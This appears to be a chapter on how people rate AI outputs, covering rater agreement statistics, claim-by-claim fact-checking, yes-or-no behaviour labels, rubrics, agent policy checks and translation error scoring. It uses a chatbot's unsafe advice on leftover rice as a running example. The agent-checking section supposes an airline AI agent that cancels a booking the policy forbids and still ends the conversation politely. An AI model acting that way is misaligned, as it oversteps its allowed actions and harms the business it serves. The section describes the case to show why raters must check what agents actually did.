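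Checking every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each rater had judged a random half of the clauses. They compared the resulting order of the summaries with the original order using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They report a tau of 0.89, although their detailed results range from 0.78 to 0.89. Ignoring ties, this means about 89% to 95% of pairs kept their order. These figures slightly overstate how well the shortcut works, because the judgements in the half were also part of the full set. The spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. On the biomedical articles, raters who judged 30% of the clauses or fewer would have differed more than those who scored whole summaries.

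The shortcut worked because the summaries from 2023 contained many errors, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. If a response contains a single false claim, checking a random half of its claims will miss it half the time. If Ruth had checked two of the five claims about rice at random, she would have had a 60% chance of missing the dangerous one. Sampling may therefore be good enough for comparing error-prone systems, but it is a poor way to confirm that an individual answer has no false claims.

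### Finding the evidence

When a source document is several thousand words long, finding evidence is a large part of the rater's job. Krishna and colleagues tested whether highlighting the relevant sentences would help. They altered 50 clauses from human-written summaries, for example by swapping names or inserting a negation, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged the clauses with no highlights, with highlights from the best algorithm the researchers had found, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

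| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Chosen by algorithm | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

The highlights saved raters time at the start of a summary, but saved less as raters got to know the source. Almost all of the five raters who answered a questionnaire said they had needed to read the whole document. Highlights also help little with an unsupported clause, because the rater has to search the rest of the document before concluding that nothing supports it.

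In these experiments, the researchers supplied the document. A chatbot's answer about rice comes with no source, so Ruth and Daniel have to find their own and may find different ones. Agreement figures from summaries don't measure how often using different sources would lead them to give different marks.

### Starting from what the response should contain

Krishna and colleagues' raters checked whether the summaries' statements were faithful, and their scores did not reflect what a summary left out. An older approach, in use since the Pyramid method of 2004, checks in the opposite direction by breaking human-written summaries into small pieces of content and looking for those pieces in a system's summary.

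Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, used a version of this approach to build RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 labelled summaries by 28 systems. The researchers themselves split each reference summary into what they called atomic content units. They wrote one unit for the main information in a sentence and further units for its other facts, repeating just enough context to make each one clear. Crowdworkers then said whether each unit appeared in a system's summary. The basic score is

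f = matched units / all units in the reference

A summary that contains three of five units scores 0.6. This rewards a system for saying more, so Liu and colleagues also calculated a version with a penalty for length:

adjusted score = f × exp(min(0, (1 − L / R) / c))

L is the number of words in the system's summary, R is the number in the reference, and c is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its score. If a summary is twice as long as the reference and c is 2, a score of 0.6 falls to about 0.36. Liu and colleagues chose c so that the adjusted scores no longer correlated with length.

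Krippendorff's alpha for the unit-based scores was 0.76. For 100 of the articles, the same pool of crowdworkers also rated summaries from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.35 when they rated how much they liked a summary without seeing the article, 0.22 when they rated how well it covered the article's important content, and 0.27 when they rated its similarity to the reference. The similarity ratings are the fairest comparison, since the crowdworkers also saw the reference when they matched units.

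The gap is large, but the crowdworkers did only half of the unit-based task. The researchers had already chosen the units, so the 0.76 doesn't reflect any disagreement about how to split a reference. Liu and colleagues accept that different people would write different units, but argue that this doesn't bias comparisons between systems, because every summary of an article is checked against the same list. The argument is weaker for a single summary's label, which could change with the list.

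The methods also ranked the systems differently. Crowdworkers rated GPT-3's summaries highest for coverage among those of the four models, at 3.76 out of 5, but these summaries contained the smallest share of the reference units, at 0.268. BRIO, a smaller model trained for summarisation, scored 3.49 for coverage and matched 0.429 of the units. The crowdworkers even rated the reference summaries below those of all four models.

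Liu and colleagues suspect that the coverage ratings mostly reflected general taste. Across 12 systems, the ratings correlated at 0.93 with how much crowdworkers who hadn't seen the article liked the summaries, and at 0.88 with summary length. Liu and colleagues also allow that the references may have been a poor standard. The references averaged only 55 words, and a summary could cover an article well while choosing different facts. Researchers still rely on the unit scores. *PreSumm* (2025) uses them as the correct answers for a model that predicts from a document alone how well systems will summarise it.

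### Checking what an agent did

An AI agent uses software tools to read and change data, so a rater must check what it did as well as what it said. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a booking that can't be cancelled under the airline's policy. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. A rater who doesn't compare the cancellation with the policy may find every message satisfactory.

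Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used this case and others from tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Two people independently labelled 120 conversations. The guideline required them to check, in order, what the policy permits, whether the request met the preconditions, and how the agent's actions compared with the observed facts. They could use only the policy and the evidence provided, including a record of every attempt to change data, and not their expectations of how agents behave. They didn't know which model had produced a conversation or the result of any automatic evaluation.

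The two raters answered three yes-or-no questions about each conversation. Im found low agreement in their first judgements of policy compliance. The raters then met to discuss the criterion, amended the guideline and independently judged compliance again on all 120 conversations. Im had specified this procedure in advance and allowed only one repetition.

| Question | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
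|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Was it right to change the data, or to leave them alone? | 75.0% | 0.477 | 0.526 |
| Did it comply with the policy? Before the amendment | 65.0% | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Did it comply with the policy? After the amendment | 74.2% | 0.306 | 0.595 |

The raters agreed on 11 more conversations after the amendment, and AC1 nearly doubled, but kappa fell slightly. Kappa fell because both raters had started to answer "compliant" more often, which is the kappa paradox again.

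The amendment also changed what counted as compliance. An agent now complied if the final state of the data complied with the policy, even if it had made a mistake earlier in the conversation and corrected it. Ignoring corrected mistakes removes one cause of disagreement. But the rule would be wrong for a bank that wants to know whether its agent ever discloses an account balance before checking the customer's identity, because the final state would not show the disclosure.

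The two raters were Im and a colleague at the same company, and by the second round they had already seen every conversation. Raters without that shared background might agree less. Im did not compare the procedure with a single overall rating, so the study provides no evidence on whether the ordered checks helped. It does show that raters who follow the same steps can still disagree often, especially when they have to interpret a policy rather than look up a fact.

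### How claim-level checks go wrong

Raters can disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins. Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) try to define one by grammar, using software that splits sentences automatically. Under their rules, a claim needs splitting if, for example, it joins two clauses that each have their own subject and verb. In a sample of 200 claims checked by hand, this kind of analysis wrongly flagged 4% as needing splitting, compared with 19% for a search for words such as "and" and "because".

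Splitting by grammar can still put the boundary in the wrong place. The software also splits at adverbial clauses, such as "if the user reheats it thoroughly". This would split the fifth claim about rice into "rice left out overnight is safe" and "the user reheats it thoroughly". The first part loses the condition, and the second is no longer a factual claim that Ruth can check. If she rewrites the second part as the advice "reheat rice thoroughly" and marks it as supported, the answer's score rises from four out of five to five out of six, although the answer hasn't changed.

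Tran and colleagues try to avoid losing information when they split a response into claims. Their software checks for pronouns that no longer refer to anything and for missing names, dates and amounts, since leaving out one detail can turn a false claim into a true one. They also cite research in which splitting claims too finely made fact-checking worse. A team that uses human raters can avoid some of these problems by splitting each response once and giving every rater the same list of claims. But the raters will then appear to agree more than they would if each had split the response separately, and any mistakes in the list will affect all of them.

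Checking claims one at a time doesn't catch omissions, because the rater has no claim to mark. If the chatbot had left out its advice about overnight rice, all four remaining claims would be correct and the answer would score 1. But it still wouldn't tell the user the most important thing, which is to put the rice in the fridge within an hour or two. To catch omissions, a project needs a list of what a good answer should contain, such as Liu and colleagues' units or a fixed set of questions. Someone has to write that list for each prompt, and an open-ended request may have several good answers that share little content.

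A response can mislead even if every claim in it is true. A chatbot might say that thorough reheating kills most bacteria in rice, and that many people eat rice left out overnight without falling ill. Both claims are true, so a rater who checks them separately would pass them, but together they suggest that the practice is safe. Rashkin and colleagues reduce this risk by having raters judge the whole output and fail it if misleading wording or missing context misrepresents the source. However, a single "no" doesn't identify the faulty part. A project could ask raters to mark each claim and then say whether the whole response leaves a false impression, although they may find it as hard to agree on the last question as on an overall score.

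Some raters can't judge the evidence reliably, even when the work is broken into yes-or-no questions. Krishna and colleagues screened crowdworkers by asking them to spot altered clauses in summaries of science fiction stories. The crowdworkers were right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience reached 90% and 0.71 on the same kind of task.

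Rashkin and colleagues let raters flag an item if its source required expert knowledge. Flagged items left that rater's queue, and the agreement figures excluded the flagged ratings. This is sensible, but the figures therefore cover only the items raters felt able to judge. Flagging also doesn't catch raters who confidently misread a technical source.

Even a capable rater can't judge evidence that the project has accidentally cut off. In one of Im's experiments, an automatic checker had to approve an agent's changes to customers' orders, but the software showed it only the first 800 characters of each message. One order's status appeared at character 950, and the checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that status. Im later found a similar fault in the material prepared for the human raters and corrected it before they began. Otherwise, both raters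 could have followed every step, agreed that the evidence was missing and recorded the same wrong label.

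## Replacing the scale with yes-or-no questions

Fact-checking can establish whether a response is true, but not whether it is consistent, considerate or complete. Raters can label each of those qualities by giving it a score or by marking the specific features that make it up as present or absent.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) replaced scale ratings of chatbot conversations with yes-or-no questions. A rater who scores consistency from 1 to 5 has to decide what counts as inconsistent and how many points to deduct for each lapse. Raters instead gave every chatbot message three yes-or-no labels: whether it contradicted something the chatbot had said earlier, whether it contradicted or misremembered something the user had said, and whether it repeated earlier information inappropriately. The measure is then the share of messages with each fault. Raters still have to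 judge what is inappropriate, but they do so one message at a time and don't choose a number.

### Writing the items

Finch and colleagues started from published lists of chatbot errors and good behaviours and wrote a yes-or-no definition for each. They define an antisocial message as one that is insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar. Raters could disagree about what fits that definition, so the instructions include borderline cases. If a user says pizza is the best food and the chatbot replies "You're crazy", the message is not antisocial, because it expresses an opinion rather than degrading the user. If the user mentions a trip to the aquarium with a friend and the chatbot calls the friend annoying, the message is antisocial. Raters who are still unsure should ask whether most people would find the message shockingly inappropriate.

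Unlike these labels, which apply to any conversation, a rubric can list what a good answer to one particular request should contain. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write such lists for 1,147 requests, usually with four to six yes-or-no items each. RubricBench covers general chat, coding, science, safety and following instructions, while some earlier collections with human-written rubrics cover a single field, such as medicine in HealthBench (2025).

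The experts wrote the items without seeing any responses, so they could not tailor them to an answer they liked. They included requirements the user had left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Two people drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping the items that had consensus and removing subjective or ambiguous ones. The team then checked for contradictions and overlaps, and tried out rubrics on other responses. Removing subjective items makes a rubric easier to apply, but it may also remove something that matters, such as whether a message of condolence sounds sincere. Zhang and colleagues accept that yes-or-no items may miss gradations of quality in tasks such as creative writing.

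For the question about leftover rice, a rubric might have one item on whether the answer tells the user to refrigerate the rice within an hour or two, and another on whether it warns against eating rice left out overnight. The chatbot's answer fails the second item, and Ruth can see this without knowing anything about bacteria, because the item's author has already looked up the facts. The first item would let her catch an omission that she would miss by checking the answer claim by claim. But if the author had believed that reheating makes the rice safe, the rubric would not have included the danger, and Ruth and Daniel could both have given the answer full marks.

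Each item should ask about one thing, and raters should be able to answer it from the material in front of them. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, apply this principle to an automatic system that checks AI agents against long lists of rules. They accept "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" as an item, but require a question about compliance with all relevant rules of the SEC, the US financial regulator, to be broken into more specific items first.

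Their items also allow a third answer, "not applicable", for when the rule doesn't apply to the conversation or when it does but the record doesn't contain enough information to judge. Pitis and colleagues point out that a project can ignore a rule that doesn't apply, but may want someone to look into one that raters couldn't judge. To tell the two apart, they suggest asking about a rule's precondition as a separate item.

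### Piloting and training

First drafts of items can work badly. Finch and colleagues ran four pilot rounds with 14 students and revised the instructions after each. In the first round, raters handled four to nine labels at a time, complained that there were too many to keep track of, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.18. Finch and colleagues then split the work into more tasks, each with one to four related labels, and alpha rose to 0.49 in the second round.

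Part of the rise probably came from a change of raters, since most of the second group were postgraduates. Among postgraduates alone, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. This is modest evidence that shorter lists help, because the comparison involves only four people in each round and they labelled different conversations.

The first two rounds also exposed recurring misunderstandings. Finch and colleagues listed the cases that should and shouldn't count for each label, focusing on messages that raters had got wrong, and edited real conversations to include these cases. A new rater practised on three of these conversations per task and saw the correct labels, with explanations, after each one. The third conversation was also an entry test. Raters could get at most one message wrong on the tasks for antisocial and uninterpretable messages, and at most two on each of the other six.

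In the third pilot, alpha was 0.43 among all the students who had done the practice and 0.45 among those who had passed. Finch and colleagues say the pilot was too small to show whether this difference is meaningful. They kept the practice sessions partly because the students had found them useful.

### Behaviour labels against ratings of the same conversations

The finished method, ABC-Eval, has 16 behaviour labels. Besides the three for consistency, they include showing empathy, ignoring the user, changing the subject, and getting facts or common knowledge wrong. Finch and colleagues compared it with three other methods on 400 conversations between 46 undergraduates and four chatbots: Blender2, Blender-Decode, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora. Each conversation had about 30 messages. The chatbots were among the best open-domain ones available in late 2021, but today's systems are far more capable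 and make different mistakes.

Paid raters who had not taken part in the conversations then judged them by all four methods. The ratings and comparisons covered eight qualities: consistency, emotional understanding, engagingness, grammar, informativeness, proactivity, relevance and overall quality.

| Method | What the rater records | Median time | Estimated cost for 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
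| Whole-conversation ratings | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | 2.8 minutes | $374 |
| Comparisons | Eight choices between two conversations | 4.4 minutes | $290 |
| Message ratings | Eight scores from 1 to 5 for every chatbot message | 19.9 minutes | $2,658 |
| ABC-Eval, all labels | Sixteen yes-or-no labels for every chatbot message | 25.6 minutes | $3,414 |
| ABC-Eval, final selection | The labels that worked best | 15.2 minutes | $2,023 |

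The times are per conversation, except that the cost estimate for comparisons makes sense only if the 4.4 minutes covers a pair.

To measure agreement, a second person judged 100 of the conversations. Most of the behaviour labels had a higher alpha than most of the ratings and comparisons. Agreement was similar for ratings and comparisons, although raters agreed more when comparing two conversations for overall quality than when scoring each one. The alphas for antisocial and uninterpretable messages are very uncertain because the chatbots produced hardly any.

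Some of the behaviour labels' advantage may come from training. Finch and colleagues describe practice conversations and an entry test only for the eight behaviour tasks. All the raters came from the same pool of 125 experienced workers, but those who gave scores or made comparisons apparently received definitions without practice or screening. Some of them might have agreed more if they had first worked through three conversations with feedback. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effects of training and screening.

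To test validity rather than agreement, Finch and colleagues also checked how well each measure predicted the quality scores given by the undergraduates who had held the conversations. For emotional understanding, relevance and consistency, the behaviour labels generally predicted the users' scores better than the matching ratings did, and comparisons did worst. Errors of common knowledge were among the strongest predictors, but labels for correct and incorrect specialist or encyclopaedic facts predicted the scores poorly. Users may not have noticed false facts, or there may have been too few to affect the scores much. Fewer than 1% of Blender2's messages contained one.

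Together, the 16 behaviour labels accounted for more of the variation in users' satisfaction scores than the full set of ratings or comparisons, which covered seven separate qualities. But this analysis left out the outside raters' own judgements of overall quality, so it didn't test whether the behaviour labels predict satisfaction better than one direct rating.

A third test counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly on each measure, using 32 conversations per chatbot. At the 5% level, the behaviour labels separated 3.3 pairs on average, message ratings also 3.3, whole-conversation ratings 2.3 and comparisons 0.8. These averages are only a rough guide because the measures cover different qualities. Some behaviour labels did much better than the nearest rating, such as those for self-contradiction, which separated five pairs while scores for consistency separated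 two. But the averages suggest that much of the gain in sensitivity came from judging one message at a time, since 1-to-5 scores for each message did about as well as yes-or-no answers.

The final set of labels was cheaper than message ratings, and Finch and colleagues report that it had better agreement, coverage and sensitivity than the alternatives. However, they chose the labels that did well on these same conversations, so the set would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

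Finch and colleagues recommend behaviour labels for finding a chatbot's particular strengths and weaknesses. For overall quality, they think whole-conversation ratings may be the most cost-effective and robust method. Each rating takes 2.8 minutes, so five ratings of a conversation take about as long as one person needs to apply the final behaviour labels. The study did not test whether an average of five ratings would predict users' scores as well as the labels did.

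### Finer questions about images

An image generator's output can be judged in similar ways, because a text prompt lists things that should appear in the picture. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 judgements of images that four generators had made from some 2,000 prompts. One prompt asks for a cartoon cat in a professor's outfit, writing a book with a particular title. Raters judged how well the images matched their prompts in four ways:

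- They gave the whole image one score on a scale.
- They marked individual words in the prompt according to whether the image showed them.
- They answered questions based on the prompt, such as whether the picture contains a cat.
- They chose the better match from two images side by side.

Wiles and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used two sets of prompts. They resampled the first from existing datasets and built the second largely with a language model to cover particular skills, such as counting or writing text inside an image. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the three methods that judge one image at a time.

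| Prompts | Generator | One score | Words | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | Imagen | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Existing datasets | Muse | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Existing datasets | SDXL | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Existing datasets | SD1.5 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Built by skill | Imagen | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Built by skill | Muse | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Built by skill | SDXL | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
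| Built by skill | SD1.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Raters usually agreed more when they judged words or answered questions than when they gave a single score. This gap was consistent on the prompts built by skill. On the prompts from existing datasets, the single score had higher agreement than the questions for Muse and SDXL, and slightly higher agreement than the words for SDXL. Without SD1.5, agreement on these prompts would average 0.73 for the single score and 0.66 for the questions.

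Wiles and colleagues suspect that SD1.5's alpha of 0.36 is due to its poorer images, but poor images alone don't explain it. SD1.5 also got the lowest scores on the prompts built by skill, yet raters using the scale there agreed about its images slightly more than about the other generators'. The alphas also measure agreement about different things (a whole image, a word or the answer to a question), so small gaps between columns mean little.

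Raters agreed less when they chose between two images. Alpha averaged 0.45 on the first set of prompts and 0.49 on the second, and it was below 0.5 in half of the twelve comparisons between generators. Asking Dsouza and Kovatchev's students which of two chatbot responses was better did not make them more consistent either.

Two methods with good agreement could still lead to different conclusions. On the prompts from existing datasets, SD1.5 had the lowest average of the four generators when raters answered questions, at 0.76 out of 1. When they marked words, it averaged 0.86, just behind SDXL at 0.87. The two methods therefore seem to capture somewhat different qualities, even though both assess whether an image matches its prompt.

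Some prompts are hard to judge by any method. Raters may not know what a bottle of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) looks like, and they may imagine a futuristic sculpture differently. Wiles and colleagues repeated their analysis using only prompts on which raters had agreed reasonably well (531 from the first set and 725 from the second), and the methods conflicted less often. They acknowledge that this filtering may remove meaningful prompts. For example, a project that drops every prompt about style because raters disagree will get more consistent labels but no information about how well a generator handles style.

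### How much depends on the items

The choice of yes-or-no questions can greatly affect raters' accuracy. Each request in RubricBench comes with two responses, one of which people had preferred. Zhang and colleagues took 100 of these pairs at random and asked two experienced raters to pick the better response using a rubric. Their choices matched the recorded preference 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people, but 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, a Google language model. Guessing would give about 50%. When Gemini judged the pairs itself, its accuracy was 83.0% with the human-written rubrics and 54.0% with its own.

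One request shows how a rubric can mislead. The user gives an amount of 120,000 and a period of 30 years and asks what the savings will be, but doesn't give an interest rate. The human-written rubric checks whether the response points out the missing information, avoids calculating from a guess and asks the user for the rate. The model-written rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right given the response's assumptions. A response that assumes a rate of 3% passes the second rubric and fails the first, while a response that asks for the rate does the opposite. Raters could agree completely when applying either rubric, so their agreement wouldn't show which one tests the right thing.

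A user might reasonably prefer an estimate with a clearly stated assumption to a request for more information, in which case the human-written rubric would be the misleading one. Each rubric reflects a view of what the user needs, and a rater who follows it has little chance to object to that view.

Zhang and colleagues also compared human-written rubrics with those from five automatic methods. The automatic rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human items, and between 54% and 76% of their own items matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of the unmatched items may have been sensible. A language model did the matching, although people agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200 items. Even so, the human and automatic rubrics clearly covered different things.

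The gap between 92% and 61% is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how much a good rubric helps, because the two raters never judged the pairs without a rubric. They might have reached 85% unaided, in which case the good rubric helped a little and the bad one hurt a lot. Both raters also used both kinds of rubric, so remembering a pair could have influenced their second judgement of it.

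The pairs were also unusually hard. Zhang and colleagues selected them for features such as complicated requests, flawed reasoning, or a worse response that was much longer, better formatted or more confident. A rubric that keeps raters' attention on what the user asked for is likely to help most when the worse response looks impressive, so the difference between good and bad rubrics may be smaller for ordinary pairs.

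### When does a rule apply?

Raters can also disagree about a clear question because they don't know when it applies. Pitis and colleagues had a language model write conversations between users and AI agents and label whether the agents met particular legal requirements. To check the labels, three of the researchers independently judged 75 items, each pairing a conversation with a requirement from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (GDPR) or a US rule on investment advice. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" without seeing the original labels.

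In the first round, raters saw the requirement but not the conditions that trigger it. Pairs of raters agreed on 65–73% of the items, with kappas of 0.49 to 0.60. If "no" and "not applicable" count as the same answer, agreement rises to 88–92%, with kappas of 0.72 to 0.82. So the raters mostly agreed on whether the agent had done what the requirement described, but disagreed much more about whether the requirement applied.

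Pitis and colleagues then wrote out the conditions that trigger each requirement and had the raters judge 35 of the 38 contested items again. They left out three items on which all the raters had rejected the original label. The other 35 appear to be the items on which the raters had disagreed among themselves. The published agreement rates imply that any two raters had given the same answer to only about 9 to 15 of these items in the first round.

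When the raters could see the trigger conditions, they largely agreed on the 35 items, with kappas of 0.74, 0.73 and 0.91 for the three pairs. This large improvement fits the pattern of the earlier disagreements. But some improvement was likely anyway, because Pitis and colleagues had picked items with low agreement. Raters who look at a difficult item a second time may think harder, or happen to agree by luck. Pitis and colleagues report no control group of items judged again without the conditions, which would have shown how much of the improvement to expect from this.

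The other 40 items did not go through the second round either, so there is no comparable figure for the full set, unlike in Im's study of customer-service agents.

Even with clearer conditions, the raters agreed less with the original labels than with one another. Their kappas with the original labels were 0.57 to 0.61 on the 35 items, even though the language model had worked from the same conditions. All three raters still rejected the original label on 5 of the 75 items, and two of the three rejected it on another 4.

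Simpler items caused fewer problems, even without extra conditions to guide the raters. The same three people judged another 75 items from a general collection, with questions such as "Did the agent call a tool?" Pairs of raters gave the same answer on 76% to 81% of the items, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.71. Raters can tell whether an agent called a tool without interpreting a law. A project can expect good agreement on items like this, but they may not cover what its team most wants to know.

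### When raters agree on the total but not the items

Yes-or-no items do not always produce high agreement, even among trained raters. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models could replace people in marking students' written answers. The human marks came from an earlier German assessment in which students searched online and then argued a case. Because students wrote the answers, the results are evidence about how raters use a rubric, not about AI outputs.

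For the four economics tasks, between two and four people marked each of 370 answers. They had received explanations of the criteria, tried them out and discussed the results. Krippendorff's alpha varied widely:

| Criterion | Energy nudges | Pilots' strike | Start-up location | Wind park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to the problem (yes or no) | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Reaches a clear conclusion (yes or no) | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
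| Makes a coherent economic argument (yes or no) | 0.17 | Not rated | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Gives the specific arguments required (yes or no) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Coherence (0 to 3) | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Number of arguments (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average of the criteria | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Raters can disagree even on a question that sounds easy, such as whether an answer reaches a clear conclusion. On the task about energy nudges, all the raters gave the same answer to this question for only 29% of the students, when three people tossing coins would agree 25% of the time. The question worked much better on the task about where to locate a start-up, so piloting an item on one task may reveal little about how it will work on another.

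The two graded criteria had an average alpha of 0.46 across the tasks, compared with 0.35 for the yes-or-no criteria in the table. Credit for near misses may have raised the graded criteria's alphas, and the kappa paradox probably lowered the figures for references to the problem, because nearly every answer got the same mark on that criterion. Raters were unanimous more often on most of the yes-or-no criteria than on the graded ones. Which format looks more reliable depends on whether a project needs identical labels or only similar ones.

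Agreement on the average was at least as high as on any single criterion in the table. Baumartz and colleagues calculated each rater's average from the marks for separate criteria, and no rater gave an overall rating. The result is therefore evidence about combining separate judgements, not about asking raters for an overall one.

The higher agreement has two likely causes. First, averaging cancels out some of the raters' differences on individual criteria, as it did when Krishna and colleagues averaged judgements of clauses. Second, the raters began by deciding whether a student had made a serious attempt at the task, and an answer that failed this test got the lowest mark on everything else. About 6% of the marks on this test were fails. Raters who agreed that an answer had failed therefore automatically gave it the same total, and a few such answers far below the rest can raise alpha considerably.

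Matching totals can also hide disagreement. Suppose Ruth and Daniel mark a chatbot's answer against six yes-or-no items. Ruth passes it on the first four and Daniel on the last four, so both record four out of six. They disagree on four of the six items, but anyone who looks only at the totals will think they agree perfectly. That may not matter to a team comparing the average quality of two chatbots, but a team deciding what to fix would get conflicting reports on most of the items.

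## Assessing how much an error or a harm matters

A rater can't tell from a list of faults alone which answer is worse. Suppose a second chatbot answers the question about leftover rice. It misspells "refrigerate", makes the same point twice and recommends a needlessly large dish, but it tells the user to throw away rice left out overnight. This answer is worse by a count of faults, since the original has only one, but that one could make somebody ill.

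A full impact assessment asks whom a fault could affect, how badly, how likely that is, and whether anyone could undo the damage. For the claim that reheating makes overnight rice safe, a completed record might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who could it affect? | The user and anyone who shares the meal |
| How badly? | A healthy adult would probably recover within a day or so, but a small child or a frail older person could become seriously ill |
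| How likely is it? | Unknown: the user has to leave rice out, believe the answer and eat the rice, and enough toxin has to have formed |
| Could anyone undo it? | Not once the user has eaten the rice, though most people would get better |

Ruth and Daniel were thinking of different people when they rated this harm, so they may agree about the illness even though their ratings differ. A single question about severity hides this because each rater has to choose whom to imagine. Separate questions reveal it, but some are hard to answer. Ruth can look up whether the toxin survives reheating, but not how many of the chatbot's users will eat the rice.

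In many projects, raters judge only how bad a fault is. The best measurements of this kind of rating come from machine translation. WMT, an annual conference that runs a competition between translation systems, has used several rating methods, sometimes on the same translations.

### Three ways of scoring a translation

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, compared three methods:

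| Method | What the rater does | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Assessment | Reads the source and the translation | The rater picks a number from 0 to 100 |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error, chooses its type from a fixed list and grades it as minor or major | A formula |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks each error and grades it as minor or major, without choosing a type | The rater picks a number from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view |

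Direct Assessment is a direct scale rating, although WMT has added descriptions of the points on the scale since 2022. The usual formula for MQM is

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

Kocmi and colleagues' guidelines define an error as major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text difficult to read or less usable. An error is minor if the style, grammar or word choice could be better. A translation with no marked errors scores 0, and one with two major errors and three minor ones scores −13.

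The tutorial for ESA raters shows how the final score can add information to the marked errors. In one example, the German sentence means "The dog ran outside". The tutorial tells raters to mark a minor error in the translation "The dog walked outside" and give it a score of 80. "The dog stayed inside" and a version that leaves out the dog each have a major error, but the first gets 20 and the second gets 5. The MQM formula would deduct five points for either major error. Another example is awkward but has no particular word to mark, so raters mark nothing and give it about 70. The formula would give it a perfect score.

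Kocmi and colleagues raise two other objections to the formula. Longer texts get lower scores because they have room for more errors. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and the same passage repeated once scores −20. The formula can also count one mistake several times. When a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German, it used a verb for entering data, which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The rater marked both words, but gave the translation 70 out of 100.

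### The same translations under each method

The comparison used German translations of English texts from WMT's 2023 competition. Each source segment (a sentence or paragraph) had 13 translations, 12 by machines and one by a person. Eight bilingual people rated them with ESA, and so did ten translators from a different company. Ten professionals experienced with MQM used it to rate them. WMT had already collected MQM and Direct Assessment ratings of these translations, and 2,027 of the translated segments had ratings from every method.

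Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement between raters by comparing the two ESA groups with each other, and the new MQM ratings with WMT's. They also had ESA and MQM raters repeat their work two months later. The table's error rows give the percentage of cases in which both ratings, rather than only one, recorded an error in a segment.

| Measure | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters: Pearson correlation of scores | 0.482 | 0.281 |
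| Different raters: Kendall's tau | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Different raters: any error | 66.6% | 40.1% |
| Different raters: major error | 84.8% | 62.9% |
| Same rater, two months later: Pearson correlation of scores | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Same rater, two months later: Kendall's tau | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Same rater, two months later: any error | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| Same rater, two months later: major error | 82.6% | 82.1% |

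Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA did better on every measure, but Kendall's tau for repeated ratings is higher for MQM. The two groups' ESA scores also matched each other more closely than raters' scores matched their own from two months earlier, which is odd because people usually agree with themselves more than with others. The correlations may be too noisy to support fine distinctions.

The comparison between different raters was also unfair to MQM. Both ESA groups used the same software, while the new MQM raters and WMT's raters used different software and saw the translations in different orders. WMT's raters marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment and the new MQM raters marked 0.53, so the two groups couldn't agree well on which segments contain an error. The ESA groups differed much less, at 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment. ESA may well produce higher agreement than MQM, but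 the size of its lead here is weak evidence of how much the methods themselves differ.

Kocmi and colleagues could not collect a second set of Direct Assessment scores, so their study can't show whether raters agree more about a score if they mark and grade the errors first.

The MQM ratings give some evidence about how consistently people grade severity. When raters repeated their work, they marked an overlapping error in 29.3% of cases, and an overlapping error of the same severity in 16.9%. They therefore chose the same severity for about 58% of the overlapping errors. Raters graded about two-thirds of errors as minor, so choosing severities at random in those proportions would have given a match about 56% of the time. This rough calculation suggests that the raters' severity grades were little more consistent than chance.

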